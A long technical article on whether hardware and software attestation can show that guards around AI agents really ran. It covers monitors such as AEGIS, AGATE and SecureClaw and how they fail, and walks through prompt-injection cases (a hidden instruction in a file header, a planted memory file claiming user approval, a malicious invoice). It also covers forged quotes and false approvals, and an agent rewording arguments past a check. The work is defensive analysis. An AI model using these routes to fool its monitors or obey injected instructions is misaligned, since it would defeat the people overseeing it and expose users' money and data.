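Meta fixed the two problems differently. It still doesn't measure the environment variables, but the system now treats them as potentially hostile, allowing only safe characters and checking for dangerous names. A new bootloader verifies the ACPI tables, and tampering with them changes the measurement. The first fix is more fragile because the developers have to anticipate every dangerous value.

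Meta has another method for components that arrive after startup, such as models, prompts and containers. Software that the hardware has already measured checks a hash of each component before loading it and adds proof of the check to the evidence. Proof-of-Guardrail could do the same with the private agent, so that users could at least see whether the agent had changed. But users couldn't tell from the hash of a secret prompt whether the prompt was written to defeat the guard.

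Evidence can also accurately identify the rules for loading code without showing that the right code was loaded. In August 2026, Edgeless disclosed in an advisory rated critical that the policies Contrast generates did not detect every substitution of a container image. A quote identifying such a policy would be correct even if the wrong container were running under it.

In all these cases, the quote identifies the measured program, but the user draws a conclusion about everything that can affect the guard. That conclusion is justified only if the measured program keeps unmeasured code and settings from interfering, which the quote alone doesn't show.

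### Changes after the check

*SoK* (2025), a survey of trust in confidential virtual machines, describes attestation as a way to verify a workload's initial state, but the user relies on the machine after that check, sometimes long after. Security researchers call an attack that exploits this delay a time-of-check to time-of-use attack.

In *StackWarp*, Zhang, Hornetz and colleagues (2026) showed that a hostile host can disturb an AMD confidential virtual machine while it runs. The host changes a processor setting, which makes the protected program lose its place in its working memory. The program's code and launch measurement stay the same, but it no longer does what its code specifies. The attack worked on fully patched Zen 5 processors. In one demonstration, the researchers bypassed a password check. They did not attack a guard, but a guard also decides whether to allow or refuse something,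 so a host could plausibly make it fail in a similar way.

A new quote would not expose this, because the launch measurement was taken at startup and would still be correct. The same is true when a host uses Fabricked to switch on debug mode after a machine has attested. Sardar and colleagues say that most uses of attestation require repeating it throughout a connection. Repetition can catch measured changes, such as a newly loaded container, but not a disturbance that leaves every measured value unchanged.

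Evidence about how the program runs would come closer to supporting the user's conclusion. In control-flow attestation, added code records the path a program takes, and a verifier checks for jumps the approved program should never make. In *TrustMee*, Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) built a verifier for one such scheme, ReCFA. Their version doesn't use hardware to authenticate the record, although they say it could be combined with evidence from Intel or AMD. Even then, the recording code would run inside the machine that the host is disturbing, and it may not detect an attack that changes data without changing the path.

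### Errors in the verifier

A verifier can also reach a false conclusion by misreading good evidence about the right machine. In Private Processing, the WhatsApp app is the verifier. Trail of Bits found that the app read the AMD firmware's patch level from the attestation report, which the firmware itself produces. An attacker who had compromised old firmware could have made it report a newer version. AMD also states the patch level in the certificate for the signing key, where the firmware can't change it, and the app now checks it there.

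One of the August advisories for Cocos AI describes an even simpler mistake. On AMD hardware, its verifier could accept evidence with empty or missing report data, which left no binding to check. Even if the signature is valid, an "approved" verdict then wrongly implies that the verifier checked the binding.

#### What TrustMee isolates

A verifier that supports many kinds of hardware needs separate code to read each platform's evidence format, and that code processes data that an attacker may have written. Trustee, an open-source verifier, includes 11 such modules. They run inside the verifier's process and use large libraries with a history of serious bugs. An attacker who exploits the module for one platform could take over the verifier and approve false evidence for every platform.

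TrustMee moves this code into a sandbox. The attester sends its evidence and identifies a small program, called a verification component, that can read it. The verifier then:

1. Computes the component's hash and checks its signature, if it has one.
2. Runs the component in WebAssembly, a format for running untrusted code in isolation, with limits on computation and network access.
3. Compares the component's output with the reference values and the policy.
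4. Signs a result that includes the component's hash and, if available, its signer's public key.

When the attester chooses the program that judges its evidence, a malicious attester could supply one that approves everything. To prevent this, the verifier's policy has to require that the program have a known hash or a trusted signer. The verifier also has to choose the policy without relying on the program's output. Otherwise, a malicious program could label its evidence as Intel's and have the verifier judge it by Intel's rules.

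Sadri Sinaki and colleagues tested TrustMee with evidence from Intel SGX, Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP. With its components already loaded, it was about as fast as Trustee for SGX and TDX and less than 3 milliseconds slower for SEV-SNP. TrustMee's signed result also shows the relying party which code evaluated the evidence, whereas with Trustee the relying party has to trust whatever modules the verifier's operator installed.

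#### What TrustMee still assumes

The sandbox isolates a faulty component, but it can't correct the component's wrong answers. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues assume that an approved component interprets its platform's evidence correctly, and they say TrustMee cannot detect one that doesn't. If an approved component made WhatsApp's patch-level mistake, the sandbox would still isolate it, but the verdict would be wrong. If a policy trusts a signer instead of a particular hash, an attacker can also supply an old component with a known flaw until its signature expires or is revoked.

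TrustMee also assumes that the hardware reports accurate measurements, that nobody escapes the sandbox, and that no attacker controls the verifier's host. An attacker who controlled the host could take the key that signs results and approve anything. TrustMee therefore protects a verifier from the evidence it reads, but does not protect a relying party from the verifier's operator.

The reference values are outside the sandbox too, so TrustMee can't help if an attacker has altered them. A match shows only that the guard's hash is on the approved list, not who put it there or why.

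Attesting the verifier may not help either. Contrast uses a service called the coordinator to check an application's containers against a list called the manifest. OSV's *Contrast's unauthenticated recovery allows Coordinator impersonation* (2025) describes how an attacker could start a coordinator with a valid manifest but supply its secret seed, because the coordinator did not verify the seed when recovering from a restart. If the attacker then redirected network traffic to this coordinator, it could impersonate the real one to an owner who set a new manifest without comparing its root certificate. The manifest would pass validation, but the attacker would know the secret seed.

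## What if the attester is software, an observer or another agent?

A chip can measure the code that a machine loads, but it can't detect whether an agent later opened a forbidden file or whether a user approved a payment. To check such things, guards rely on reports from monitoring software, from the program that runs the agent, or from other agents and the companies behind them. No chip signs these reports, so an attacker who controls whatever writes one can falsify it without attaching a circuit board to the memory bus or exploiting a flaw in a processor's firmware.

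### AEGIS

In *Attestation is All You Need*, Li, Niu and colleagues (2026) describe AEGIS, which they designed for the large shared computing clusters on which scientists run simulations and analyse data. They are concerned about agents that have valid credentials but follow an attacker's instructions. For example, an attacker might hide an instruction in the header of an astronomy file. An agent that reads it could then send private data out through its encrypted connection to a language model, a connection the cluster has to permit.

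AEGIS checks each agent against a profile of permitted behaviour:

1. The user writes the profile, chooses a template or has a language model derive one from the task. The profile lists the files, network addresses and tools the agent may use, and how much data it may send. AEGIS ties the signed profile to the agent's job number in Slurm, the scheduler that assigns jobs to machines.
2. Probes in the Linux kernel record the agent's system calls, which are its requests to the operating system to open a file, send data or start a program.
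3. A collector on the same machine gathers these events. Once a second by default, it signs a bundle of evidence and sends it to a central verifier.
4. The verifier compares the bundle with the profile. It also compares agents with each other, because one agent could leave data in a shared folder for another to send out.
5. If the verifier finds a violation, AEGIS has the job slowed, cut off from shared files, suspended or ended, depending on how serious the violation is.

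The researchers tested four kinds of attack on a single server, three times each.

| Attack | Where the agent meets the attacker's instructions | Median data sent before detection |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned file | Shared project storage | 68 bytes |
| Shared machine | A temporary folder that another user's job can write to | 50 bytes |
| Compromised tool | The tool's output | 519 bytes |
| Cooperating agents | Several hijacked agents, one of which passes data to another | 503 bytes |

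AEGIS detected every attack in every trial, with a median delay of about 500 milliseconds. That delay mostly reflects the reporting interval, because the researchers launched each attack halfway through a one-second window and AEGIS detected it when the window closed. With ten-second windows, the delay was five seconds.

An attacker can steal a small amount of data in half a second. In a separate controlled study, the same kinds of attack sent 68, 50, 519 and 521 bytes in total, almost exactly the amounts in the table, so the attacks in the live test had probably finished before AEGIS detected them. A password or an access key fits in 50 bytes, which makes AEGIS better suited to stopping a large theft partway through than to preventing a small one.

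In the controlled study, AEGIS caught all four attacks only with an optional layer that looks for known injection patterns and is off by default. Without that layer, it missed the compromised tool. AEGIS raised no false alarms over 42 harmless actions, but with so small a sample, the true false alarm rate could be as high as 7%.

#### What a compromised kernel, collector or scheduler could hide

Li and colleagues acknowledge that AEGIS needs a trustworthy kernel, collector and scheduler. The attacker in their threat model can hijack agents but starts without administrator rights, and none of the attacks they tested targeted these components. Trusting the components is reasonable if a hijacked agent stays within its user's account, but not if the agent, or anyone else, takes over the machine.

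The kernel carries out the agent's system calls and also runs the probes that record them. A compromised kernel could open a forbidden file for the agent without triggering the probe, or record a harmless file name instead of the real one. The collector would then sign the flawed bundle as usual. The verifier's random challenges, which are meant to stop a collector from delaying its reports, would not catch this because the bundle would arrive on time and answer the challenge. An attacker in the kernel could also read the collector's memory and, unless separate hardware protects the signing key, use the key to forge entire bundles. The damage can extend to other machines. The verifier detects two cooperating agents from records of one writing a file and the other reading it, so a compromised kernel can conceal the cooperation by hiding either event.

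The collector is an ordinary program, so someone with administrator rights could replace it without altering the kernel. A false collector could drop events, reduce the byte counts or submit a quiet agent's activity under the hijacked agent's name. It could also invent violations, and AEGIS might then end an innocent scientist's job and revoke their credentials. A second monitor on the same machine could expose the false reports because the kernel would still report events correctly. If the kernel were compromised, the second monitor would receive the same false data.

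The scheduler controls which job number the agent runs under, and therefore which profile applies. It doesn't handle the evidence, so it can't remove a file access from a bundle. A compromised scheduler couldn't rewrite a signed profile, but it might start the agent under a job with a looser one. The verifier would then approve actions that the user never meant to allow, even though the evidence was accurate. The scheduler could also ignore an order to suspend the job and report that it had complied, although the verifier might notice if evidence kept arriving.

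A hardware quote wouldn't solve this, because it would cover the kernel and collector only as they were at launch.

*Extending Layered Attestation into ARM Application Run-Times* (Joia Neto, Chinea Perez and colleagues, 2026) describes ARA, a software attester that runs inside the same process as the application it monitors. It runs on ARM processors, the kind found in most phones. The phone's existing hardware-backed check covers ARA at launch. ARA then uses a recent processor feature to divide the process's memory, so that the application can call the attester at fixed entry points but can't read or change it. Before starting the application, ARA scans the application's code for the instruction that would undo this division.

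In tests by Joia Neto and colleagues, ARA had roughly 10 to 50 times less overhead than measuring from a separate process, because it doesn't have to switch processes for every measurement. Its design should protect the attester even after an attacker has taken over the application. But ARA, like AEGIS, still depends on a trusted kernel, because the kernel controls the memory of every process.

### AGATE

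A profile of permitted system calls can't show whether a user approved a particular refund. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng et al., 2026) addresses this by checking who authorised each tool call and where its data came from. In the paper's example, an agent receives maintenance instructions to copy a "deployment check" value from a file into a public internet address record. The value is really the server's access credential. Reading the file and writing to the record each look routine, but together they give the credential to an outsider.

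AGATE works inside the harness, the software that passes an agent's tool calls on for execution. It accepts authority from two sources: the operator, who declares in advance which tools the agent may use and which data and destinations need protection, and the harness, which issues an event when a user approves a call. A document stating that the user approved something has no effect. In one test, the researchers planted a memory file stating that the user had approved certain refunds indefinitely. With no tools declared in advance, AGATE refused the refund call.

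AGATE traces data by keeping fingerprints of text the agent has read and looking for them in outgoing calls. This check can fail even when every event is genuine. In a mailbox clean-up test, AGATE blocked one call, but the agent reworded the arguments and a later call to a simulated deletion tool went through. AGATE also denied at least one action in 6 of 11 harmless file-processing scenarios.

#### What a false approval would authorise

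When a user approves a call to tool t with arguments a in session s, AGATE adds this entry to its ledger:

(s, H(t, a), expiry, uses)

H is a hash, and by default the approval lasts 30 minutes and covers three uses. If an attacker caused the harness to send a false event approving a $500 refund to a particular account, AGATE would permit that refund. A different amount or recipient would produce a different hash and need another approval, and an identical second refund would trigger AGATE's separate check for repeated actions. However, an attacker who can forge approvals could satisfy that check too, and could send a new false event for every other call, so the limits on each approval don't limit what the attacker can do overall.

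A false user approval doesn't override the operator's ban on a tool or switch off the data check, so AGATE should still block a call that carries a recognisable password to an untrusted address. An operator can also configure AGATE to ignore all user approvals. A false operator declaration would do more harm, since it could allow a tool with any arguments and no expiry, or list the attacker's server as a trusted destination.

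An attacker with full control of the harness wouldn't need a false event, because they could run tool calls without consulting AGATE. Zhang and colleagues therefore include both call interception and the delivery of genuine approvals in their trusted computing base. False events matter most when the attacker has partial control, for example through a plug-in that can send approval messages but can't run tools.

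An ordinary bug could also create a false approval. When a harness reports only the result of a call, AGATE can infer that the user approved the call if it needed permission and then ran successfully, and it records that approval. If the harness mistakenly ran the call without asking the user, AGATE would record an approval that nobody gave, and that record might then cover repeats of the same call.

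Replaying the evidence wouldn't expose the mistake, because a false approval produces the same history on every replay. The researchers rebuilt the history of 63 scenarios on each of two platforms from saved events, and the result matched the live record every time. They point out that this shows the stored evidence is consistent, but not that it was accurate when the software supplied it.

*aiAuthZ* (2026) reduces this dependence on the agent's machine. Each user message carries a signature, a nonce and a timestamp, which a separate machine checks before authorising a tool call. An attacker who compromises only the agent's machine can't forge an approval, provided the signing key is kept elsewhere. But the signatures use HMAC, in which the signer and the checker share a secret key, so an attacker who took over the checking machine could forge user messages. A hijacked agent could still misuse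 any tool the user's role permits.

### Dishonest observers

An outside observer isn't exposed to a compromise of the agent's machine, but it may have its own reasons to lie. A signature on its report shows who sent it but doesn't show whether the assessment was honest.

Suppose honest observers approve every safe agent and, by mistake, 10% of unsafe ones. A fraction d of observers are dishonest and approve everything. Then

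P(approval | unsafe) = d + 0.1(1 − d).

In an invented example, a safe agent is ten times as likely to be approved as an unsafe one if every observer is honest. If one observer in five is dishonest, the probability that an unsafe agent is approved rises to 0.28, and a safe agent is only about 3.6 times as likely to be approved. Every dishonest observer has a valid key, so longer keys or stricter identity checks wouldn't change the result. Authentication is still useful for keeping out impostors and tracing a false report to its source.

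An agent that assesses another agent can also mislead unintentionally. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) describes agents that sincerely report wrong answers in fluent, confident language. Agents with similar training data tend to make the same mistakes, so a second agent's agreement may be much weaker evidence than it appears.

Agents may also make false claims about who gave them a task. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) considers a parent agent that delegates work to a child agent run by another company. If only the child's side signs the record, someone who steals the child's key can claim that any agent, including a bank's, delegated the work. The paper compares three record formats and finds that only the one that also requires the parent's signature rejects such a claim. To forge a record in that format, the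 thief would also need to steal the parent's key or persuade the parent's company to sign. A record with both signatures is evidence only of who delegated the task and what output the child released, so the output may still be false.

### When a system writes its own justification

In some designs, an agent writes a justification for an action, and a TEE allows the action only if the justification is consistent with the attested facts. Fernandez (2026) argues in *Reconstructive Authority Model* that this confuses integrity with correctness. The hardware can protect the justification from tampering and check it properly, but it can't ensure that the agent included everything relevant. If the agent leaves out a spending limit, by mistake or on purpose, the justification can pass every check and still support a forbidden payment.

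Let S_r be all the facts that determine whether an action is valid, and S_p the facts that the attestation covers. The gap between them is

δ = S_r \ S_p

The system decides using a function G of the covered facts, while the correct decision is a function F of all of them. If a fact in δ makes the action invalid, it is possible that

G(S_p) = true and F(S_r) = false.

Fernandez illustrates this with an agent that receives approval for a $10,000 transfer while the account is active and the risk is low. Before the agent sends the money, suspicious behaviour appears in another session and a regulatory alert arrives. If the attestation covers neither, every check still passes and the transfer goes ahead.

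#### If someone else writes the justification

If the bank's fraud department writes the justification instead, the agent can no longer omit a spending limit that would block its action. That is an improvement, but the fraud department may not have received the regulatory alert either. Fernandez makes the same argument about facts signed by outside services: some can't be measured, some change after the signature, and some are missing because nobody thought to include them. The central argument holds whoever writes the justification, but self-written justifications are worse because their omissions may favour the action the agent is trying to take.

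The improvement also depends on the fraud department having its own sources and not relying on a summary from the agent.

The proof assumes that the gap exists, so it doesn't support Fernandez's claim that every real system has one. If the only question is whether an account on a particular ledger holds $10,000, a current signed copy of the ledger could contain every relevant fact. The proof shows that missing facts can lead to a wrong decision, but not how often they do.

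Fernandez's proposed remedy is a gate that rechecks before each step whether the action is justified. If a required fact is unknown, the gate limits the action or stops it. In a simulation of 100,000 steps in which attestation covered a tenth of the relevant facts, 42% of the actions that ordinary attestation allowed were invalid, compared with none of those the gate allowed. This is weak evidence for the gate, because Fernandez built the gate from the same conditions that defined a valid action in the simulation. The simulated attestation system also treated unknown values as safe, but an ordinary verifier could refuse them.

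This kind of gate can detect when a listed item is missing, but not when the list itself is incomplete. It also needs accurate inputs. An attacker who controlled the monitoring software could report that every condition was met, and the gate would allow the action. Fernandez leaves false observations to future work.

### Tests that others can rerun

Some claims about an agent are easier to check because they concern what it can do in general, not what happened on one occasion. Agents increasingly find each other through public directories where they advertise their skills. Mittal points out that a typical advertisement lists a skill but not how often the agent performs it correctly. Reliable and unreliable agents look the same, so providers have little reason to pay for reliability, a problem economists call a market for lemons.

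One remedy is for an independent attester to test the agent and sign the result, but a provider could bribe the attester. Mittal therefore proposes that the attester run a public test, record the random seed (the number that determines the test's random choices) and publish a signed transcript in an append-only log, so that anyone could rerun the test. The attester could also put down a deposit, which it would lose to a harmed caller if a rerun showed that it had inflated the score.

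Mittal's general condition is that a false claim must cost more to sustain than it gains. For a bribed attester, let p be the chance that someone exposes the false result, L the attester's loss if that happens, and b the bribe. Cheating then doesn't pay if

pL > b.

Keeping p high is difficult because reruns cost money and each caller would prefer somebody else to pay for them. The paper includes a simulation but no measurements from a working network, so it is unclear how often people would rerun the tests.

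Until callers discover that an attester is corrupt, those who skipped their own tests because they trusted it are worse off than if it had never existed. Mittal argues that a corrupt attester would merely remove a convenience, because callers could go back to testing agents themselves, but this is true only after they discover the corruption. Mittal concedes that collusion can benefit the colluders in the short run.

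#### When a result can't be reproduced

Language models often give different answers to the same question. If an attester reports a score of 91% and a rerun gives 88%, the difference may be chance. A dishonest attester could exploit this by running the test ten times and publishing the best result. On a 200-question test, an agent with an independent 90% chance of answering each question correctly would typically gain about three percentage points this way. The published transcript would be genuine, and a rerun with the same seed might reproduce the lucky score. Someone checking the score would need to run the test repeatedly with other seeds to expose the bias.

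A provider could also train its agent on a public test's questions, much as a developer can tune an agent against a public guard. Keeping the questions private prevents this, but then outsiders can't rerun the test and have to trust the attester's score. Mittal accepts that the trust problem returns in full when test sets are private or outputs vary too much.

A provider can also replace the underlying model without changing the agent's advertisement, so a lower score on a rerun might mean either that the attester lied or that the agent has become worse since an honest test. Mittal proposes that each claim include the model version and expire after a set time. This helps only if the provider reports the version truthfully.

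Rerunning a test doesn't help verify past events. Another attester can retest whether an agent summarises contracts accurately, but it can't use a new test to find out whether AEGIS's collector left out a file that an agent opened last Tuesday.

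## What fails in an agent system once an attestation is false?

A false attestation does damage only when somebody acts on it. Forough and colleagues note that a verifier in an agent system can use attestation to decide whether to release secrets, authorise a tool call or accept another agent's work. If the attestation is false, these decisions can go wrong one after another.

### An invented finance agent

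Imagine a small company that has an AI agent pay its invoices. The company, the agent and the amounts are all made up. An outside developer runs the agent on a server with a TDX processor. When everyone is honest, the system works as follows:

- The guard allows payments of up to $5,000 to suppliers on an approved list and asks the company's owner about any other payment.
- A key service holds the credential for the company's bank account. It releases the credential only to a machine with a fresh, valid quote for the published version of the guard.
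- The protected machine generates two key pairs, one for its encrypted connection with the company and one for signing a log of the guard's decisions. It puts a hash of both public keys into the report data.

Suppose the developer is dishonest and has an attestation key stolen from another server, as TEE.fail made possible. The developer generates the two key pairs on an ordinary computer, uses the stolen key to sign a quote containing the hash of those keys and the approved measurement, and runs the agent on that computer without the guard.

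The first failure is that the owner wrongly believes the guard is running. For example, an invoice arrives with a hidden instruction to pay $48,000 into a new account. The real guard would have asked the owner about it. The owner gets no message and assumes all is well, because a working guard wouldn't send one for a routine payment either.

The key service then accepts the quote and releases the bank credential. The developer can now send payment orders straight to the bank, without waiting for a malicious invoice or even running the agent. Even if the key service rejects the developer's next quote, the credential still works until it expires or the bank cancels it.

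*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* recounts how the team behind WireTap, a 2025 attack on older SGX servers, used a forged attestation to join Secret Network's test network. The team received the seed from which the validators derive their shared keys.

Next, the company sends its bank statements and payroll through the encrypted connection, and the developer, who holds the private key, reads them. Forough and colleagues list conversation histories, stored documents and service credentials among the assets at risk. Agents tend to accumulate such material, so a false quote on the agent's first day could expose everything it collects afterwards. Even if the bank cancels a stolen credential, the developer still has a copy of the payroll. The company would suffer this loss even if the developer ran the guard faithfully on the unprotected computer and every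 payment decision was correct.

A false quote exposes less in some designs. Proof-of-Guardrail (Jin et al.) assumes that the developer can see the user's instructions and the agent's replies anyway, so a false quote doesn't reveal them to anyone new.

The log fails last, when the owner notices the missing $48,000 and asks what happened. The developer has written a false entry saying that the guard stopped the payment and the owner approved it. An investigator checks the entry's signature against the public key in the quote and finds it valid. The bank's records show that the money left the account but not whether a guard checked the payment, so the owner may be blamed.

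Linking the log entries with hashes doesn't help much, because whoever holds the signing key can rewrite the whole chain and sign it again. Detecting the change would require comparing the chain with an earlier copy kept elsewhere. Figuera (2026) points out in *Notarized Agents* that someone with a compromised signing key can backdate records to before the compromise, and proposes dating each record by when a public log received it. The finance agent has no such outside record of when entries were made. Even if the developer had been honest until May, nobody could tell from the log alone which entries were true and which were invented later.

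ATI's signed, hash-linked records tie each action to an agent's identity, but they have a similar weakness. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that the program that checks the agent's state runs in the same process as the agent. The records therefore give no independent evidence that the agent was in its approved state.

### A real theft after a misleading attestation

In June 2026, an attacker took about $1.7 million from Taiko, a network built on the Ethereum blockchain. The case didn't involve an AI agent, but Taiko released money much as the hypothetical key service releases its credential. Programs called provers ran in SGX enclaves and signed statements about the network's state. A contract on Ethereum registered any prover that presented an acceptable quote. A bridge, which holds funds that people move between the two networks, then paid out based on registered provers' signatures.

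BlockSec's *~$4.1M Lost* (2026) traces the theft to two mistakes. Someone had put the private key that Taiko used to sign its enclave programs in a public GitHub repository. The contract also never checked whether an enclave was in debug mode, which lets the host read the enclave's memory. The attacker could therefore:

1. Sign the approved prover with the leaked key and launch it in debug mode. In SGX, unlike in a Nitro Enclave, this leaves the measurement unchanged.
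2. Present the resulting quote, which the contract accepted.
3. Read the prover's own signing key from the enclave's memory.
4. Sign a false statement about the network's state, so that the bridge released the funds.

The quote was genuine and recorded the debug mode accurately. OpenZeppelin's audit of Taiko's protocol had listed two assumptions, that the SGX hardware was secure and that nobody had compromised the attestation process. The attacker exploited the attestation process and did not need to break the hardware.

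The Block's *Ethereum Layer 2 Taiko halts block production following exploit* reports that Taiko stopped its network and urged users to withdraw their funds. A correct check would have prevented the theft, but adding one later doesn't recover the stolen money.

### What SecureClaw loses with each component

The finance agent loses so much at once because it relies on a single quote to verify the guard, the encrypted connection and the log. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) divides an agent system into separate components and describes what fails when an attacker controls each one.

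The runtime contains the language model and plans the work. When it needs sensitive data, a gateway puts the original in a trusted data store and gives the runtime a reference ID and a short summary. A policy engine approves or refuses each action the runtime proposes. Only the executor can call outside services, such as a bank.

To stop anyone from altering a payment after its approval, the gateway adds the caller's identity and the session to the request and computes

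b = HMAC(k, request)

where k is a key that the runtime doesn't have. The policy engine's approval applies only to that value of b. The executor recomputes b from the request it is about to carry out, and also checks that the approval is recent and unused. If the runtime changes the recipient, b changes and the executor refuses.

Ma and Schmid tested this with a payment. A hostile runtime tried to turn $100 into $10,000, redirect the money, use a forged approval and reuse an old one. The executor blocked all four attempts, and all four succeeded when the researchers switched off the checks. SecureClaw also denied all 25 attacks in a larger set of tests. The attacker controlled only the runtime in these tests, and the losses in the table for the other components come from Ma and Schmid's analysis of the design.

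| Component under the attacker's control | Guarantees lost |
|---|---|
| Runtime | None, although the attacker can misuse the summaries and any action that the policy allows |
| Gateway | Secrecy of the data it reads. It may also distort requests, so that an approval no longer means what it should |
| Data store | Secrecy of the stored data, and possibly the assurance that a reference ID leads to the right data |
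| Policy engine | Control over actions, and secrecy of the information it receives |
| One of two policy evaluators (optional design) | Assurance that decisions are correct. The privacy proof no longer applies either |
| Both evaluators | Control over actions, and the privacy that the split was meant to provide |
| Executor | All control over actions, and possibly the secrecy of data that it needs to carry them out |

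The guarantees survive a hostile runtime because the runtime can only make proposals. It never holds the original data, can't produce an approval and has no connection to the bank. The gateway has to see the data to hide it from the runtime, so a hostile gateway can leak it. The gateway also writes the request that the policy engine evaluates. If it names the wrong caller, the policy engine may approve something that the real caller isn't allowed to do, and b will then protect the wrong request. But the gateway can't sign approvals, because the policy engine uses a different key, so it should still be unable to get approval for a payment that the policy forbids to everyone.

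A hostile policy engine can approve a forbidden payment, and the executor will find a valid approval for exactly that payment. The policy engine can't contact the bank, but the payment would still go through if a prompt injection made the runtime propose it. A hostile executor can make the payment without an approval.

The optional design splits the policy engine between two evaluators so that neither sees the whole request. This privacy measure doesn't guarantee correct decisions, because one dishonest evaluator can submit a wrong result with a valid authentication code.

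Ma and Schmid assume that every component except the runtime is trustworthy. An outsider could use attestation to check that assumption, but a false attestation of any component could then cause whatever loss the table lists for that component. Separating the components limits the damage only if an attacker has to falsify the evidence for each one separately. If the components share one machine and one quote, as the guard and the log do in the finance agent, a single false quote can cover them all.

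### What a valid proof is worth

A user can't see whether a particular proof is false, but can ask how much confidence a valid one justifies. Suppose that a share h of operators is honest, runs the guard and always produces a valid proof. The rest don't run the guard, and each can forge a proof with probability f. Of 1,000 operators, 1,000h honest ones and, on average, 1,000(1 − h)f dishonest ones can present a valid proof. Therefore

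P(guard ran | valid proof) = h / (h + (1 − h)f).

The table uses h = 0.8, an invented figure.

| Chance that a dishonest operator can forge (f) | Probability that the guard ran |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.988 |
| 0.5 | 0.889 |
| 1 | 0.8 |

A valid proof multiplies the odds that the guard ran by 1/f. If the user would have been 80% confident without the proof, it raises the odds from 4:1 to 80:1 when f = 0.05 and leaves them unchanged when f = 1.

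The calculation assumes that the user is equally likely to meet any of the operators and knows nothing else about them. It also assumes that the user checks the proof properly and that f is the same for every dishonest operator, although some gain more from forgery than others. The true probability is higher than the formula gives if some dishonest operators run the guard, and lower if some honest operators fail the check, perhaps because their firmware is out of date.

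Asking the same operator for more proofs doesn't help much. An operator with a stolen key can answer every request, so a hundred valid proofs provide about as much evidence as one. Repetition would help only if each forgery could fail independently.

The value of f also depends on the verification software. In February, Phala (2026) disclosed that a library for checking Intel quotes had not required verifiers to confirm the identity of the quoting enclave that signed them, so a verifier could have accepted quotes from an unauthorised enclave. Phala has fixed the flaw, but it shows that f can be above zero even when nobody has stolen an Intel key.

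The share of honest operators may also change once proofs become valuable. Jin and colleagues expect proofs to help honest developers attract users, but proofs would help forgers attract users too. If that drew in enough dishonest operators to lower h to 0.5 while f was 0.5, a valid proof would give a probability of only 0.667, less than the 0.8 that users had before anyone offered proofs.

### One broken machine or a leaked key

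In the earlier example, 200 of the 1,000 operators are dishonest. If one of them falsifies the measurement on their own server, 801 operators can present a valid proof and 800 of them run the guard, so a user who accepts a proof is right 99.9% of the time. The harm is serious for that operator's customers but doesn't spread to other operators' customers.

If the operator instead steals an attestation key and shares it with the other 199, all 1,000 can present a valid proof and the figure falls to 80%. The 800 honest operators' proofs then provide no more assurance than their own claims would, even though their machines have not been compromised. This lasts until verifiers reject the key's certificate, and it assumes that they accept any genuine Intel platform. If the key service released the credential only to one particular server, a key from another server would be useless.

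The key Taiko leaked identified a program's publisher and could not sign quotes, but the leak had a similar effect. Anyone could use it to sign the approved prover and launch it on their own SGX machine, so the attacker didn't have to break into Taiko's servers.

A shared key also undermines the separation in designs such as SecureClaw. A company might put the gateway, policy engine and executor on three machines and request a quote from each. An attacker with one stolen key could sign all three quotes, unless the verifier required them to come from particular machines or detected that they came from the same one.

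### Is a falsely attested guard worse than none?

If the user would do the same things with or without the proof, a falsely attested guard is no better or worse than no guard. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe probably wouldn't behave differently. For the finance agent, the false attestation is clearly worse than an openly missing guard, because without a quote the key service would never have released the credential and the agent couldn't have paid anybody.

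Most cases are somewhere in between, with a user who would take a small risk without a proof and a larger one with it. Let L₀ be the amount that the user would expose to an unguarded agent without a proof, L₁ the amount with one, and p the probability from the formula above. Accepting proofs then increases the expected loss if

(1 − p)L₁ > (1 − h)L₀,

which is the same as

L₁ / L₀ > (1 − h) + h/f.

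Suppose the owner gives the agent access to $1,000 without a proof and $5,000 with one, and that an unguarded agent would lose all of it. With h = 0.8, the expected loss without a proof is $200. A valid proof lowers it to about $62 if f = 0.05 but raises it to about $556 if f = 0.5. These figures leave out the benefit of letting the agent handle more money and any losses that a working guard fails to prevent.

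The owner also has to choose the limit without knowing f. A $5,000 limit may be reasonable while forgeries are rare, then suddenly become too high when someone leaks a key, even though the proofs look the same.

Jin and colleagues warn against treating their proof as proof of safety, and Ma and Schmid call false assurance the main risk of deploying SecureClaw, for example if a company overlooks a route by which the agent can act without the executor. Both warnings apply even when the attester is honest, and a compromised attester makes both problems worse. These are arguments about how people would behave, not measurements, so it isn't known how much more users entrust to an agent that presents a proof.

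The comparison depends largely on which other protections people remove once they have a proof. If the bank itself refuses any payment above $5,000 without a call to the owner, the $48,000 transfer fails whatever the quote contains. If the company persuades the bank to drop that rule because the agent now has an attested guard, it loses a protection that would have stopped the transfer despite the forged quote.

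## Can a false attestation be detected and trust in the attester withdrawn?

The owner of the finance agent noticed that something was wrong only when $48,000 had gone. Nothing in the quote could have warned them sooner. To check a signature, a verifier computes

Verify(pk, m, σ)

where pk is the public key, m the signed content and σ the signature. The answer depends on these three values and not on who made the signature or where, so a signature made with a stolen key is valid. The certificate doesn't help either, because Intel issued it before the theft and it stays valid until Intel revokes it. Anyone who hopes to expose the forgery needs information from outside the quote.

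### Signals from outside the quote

One sign of a false attestation is the same processor appearing in two places. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* notes that Intel's current quotes contain an identifier for the individual processor. If 200 dishonest operators shared one stolen key, a verification service that recorded these identifiers would find 200 supposedly separate businesses on one processor. That alone proves little, because a cloud server can host many customers' virtual machines, but it would be strong evidence of forgery if the operators claimed to own their servers or to be in different cities. This method can't catch a forger who uses a key for only one agent, and it doesn't help a user who checks a single proof and has nothing to compare it with.

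Intel's older SGX signatures let a processor sign as an anonymous member of a group, as van Schaik, Seto and colleagues explain in *SoK: SGX.Fail* (2022), a survey of attacks on SGX. In the strictest mode, even Intel couldn't tell whether two quotes came from the same processor. This protected the owner's privacy, but it also helped anyone who had stolen a key avoid detection.

Implausible contents can also reveal a false attestation, although only a careless forger would leave any. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes a forged TDX quote with nonsensical measurements. Chuang and colleagues don't mention this quote in their poster, but their results make the account credible, because they took the key from a server with Intel's highest status and could put anything into the quotes they signed.

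A forgery is harder to hide when it can be checked against records that the forger doesn't control. The finance agent's log lists the payment as approved by the owner, but the owner's messaging service may have no record of a request. The contradiction would show that the log is wrong, though not why, since a bug in a genuine guard could produce the same false entry. Somebody also has to compare the records, and in this example they would do so after the payment had been sent.

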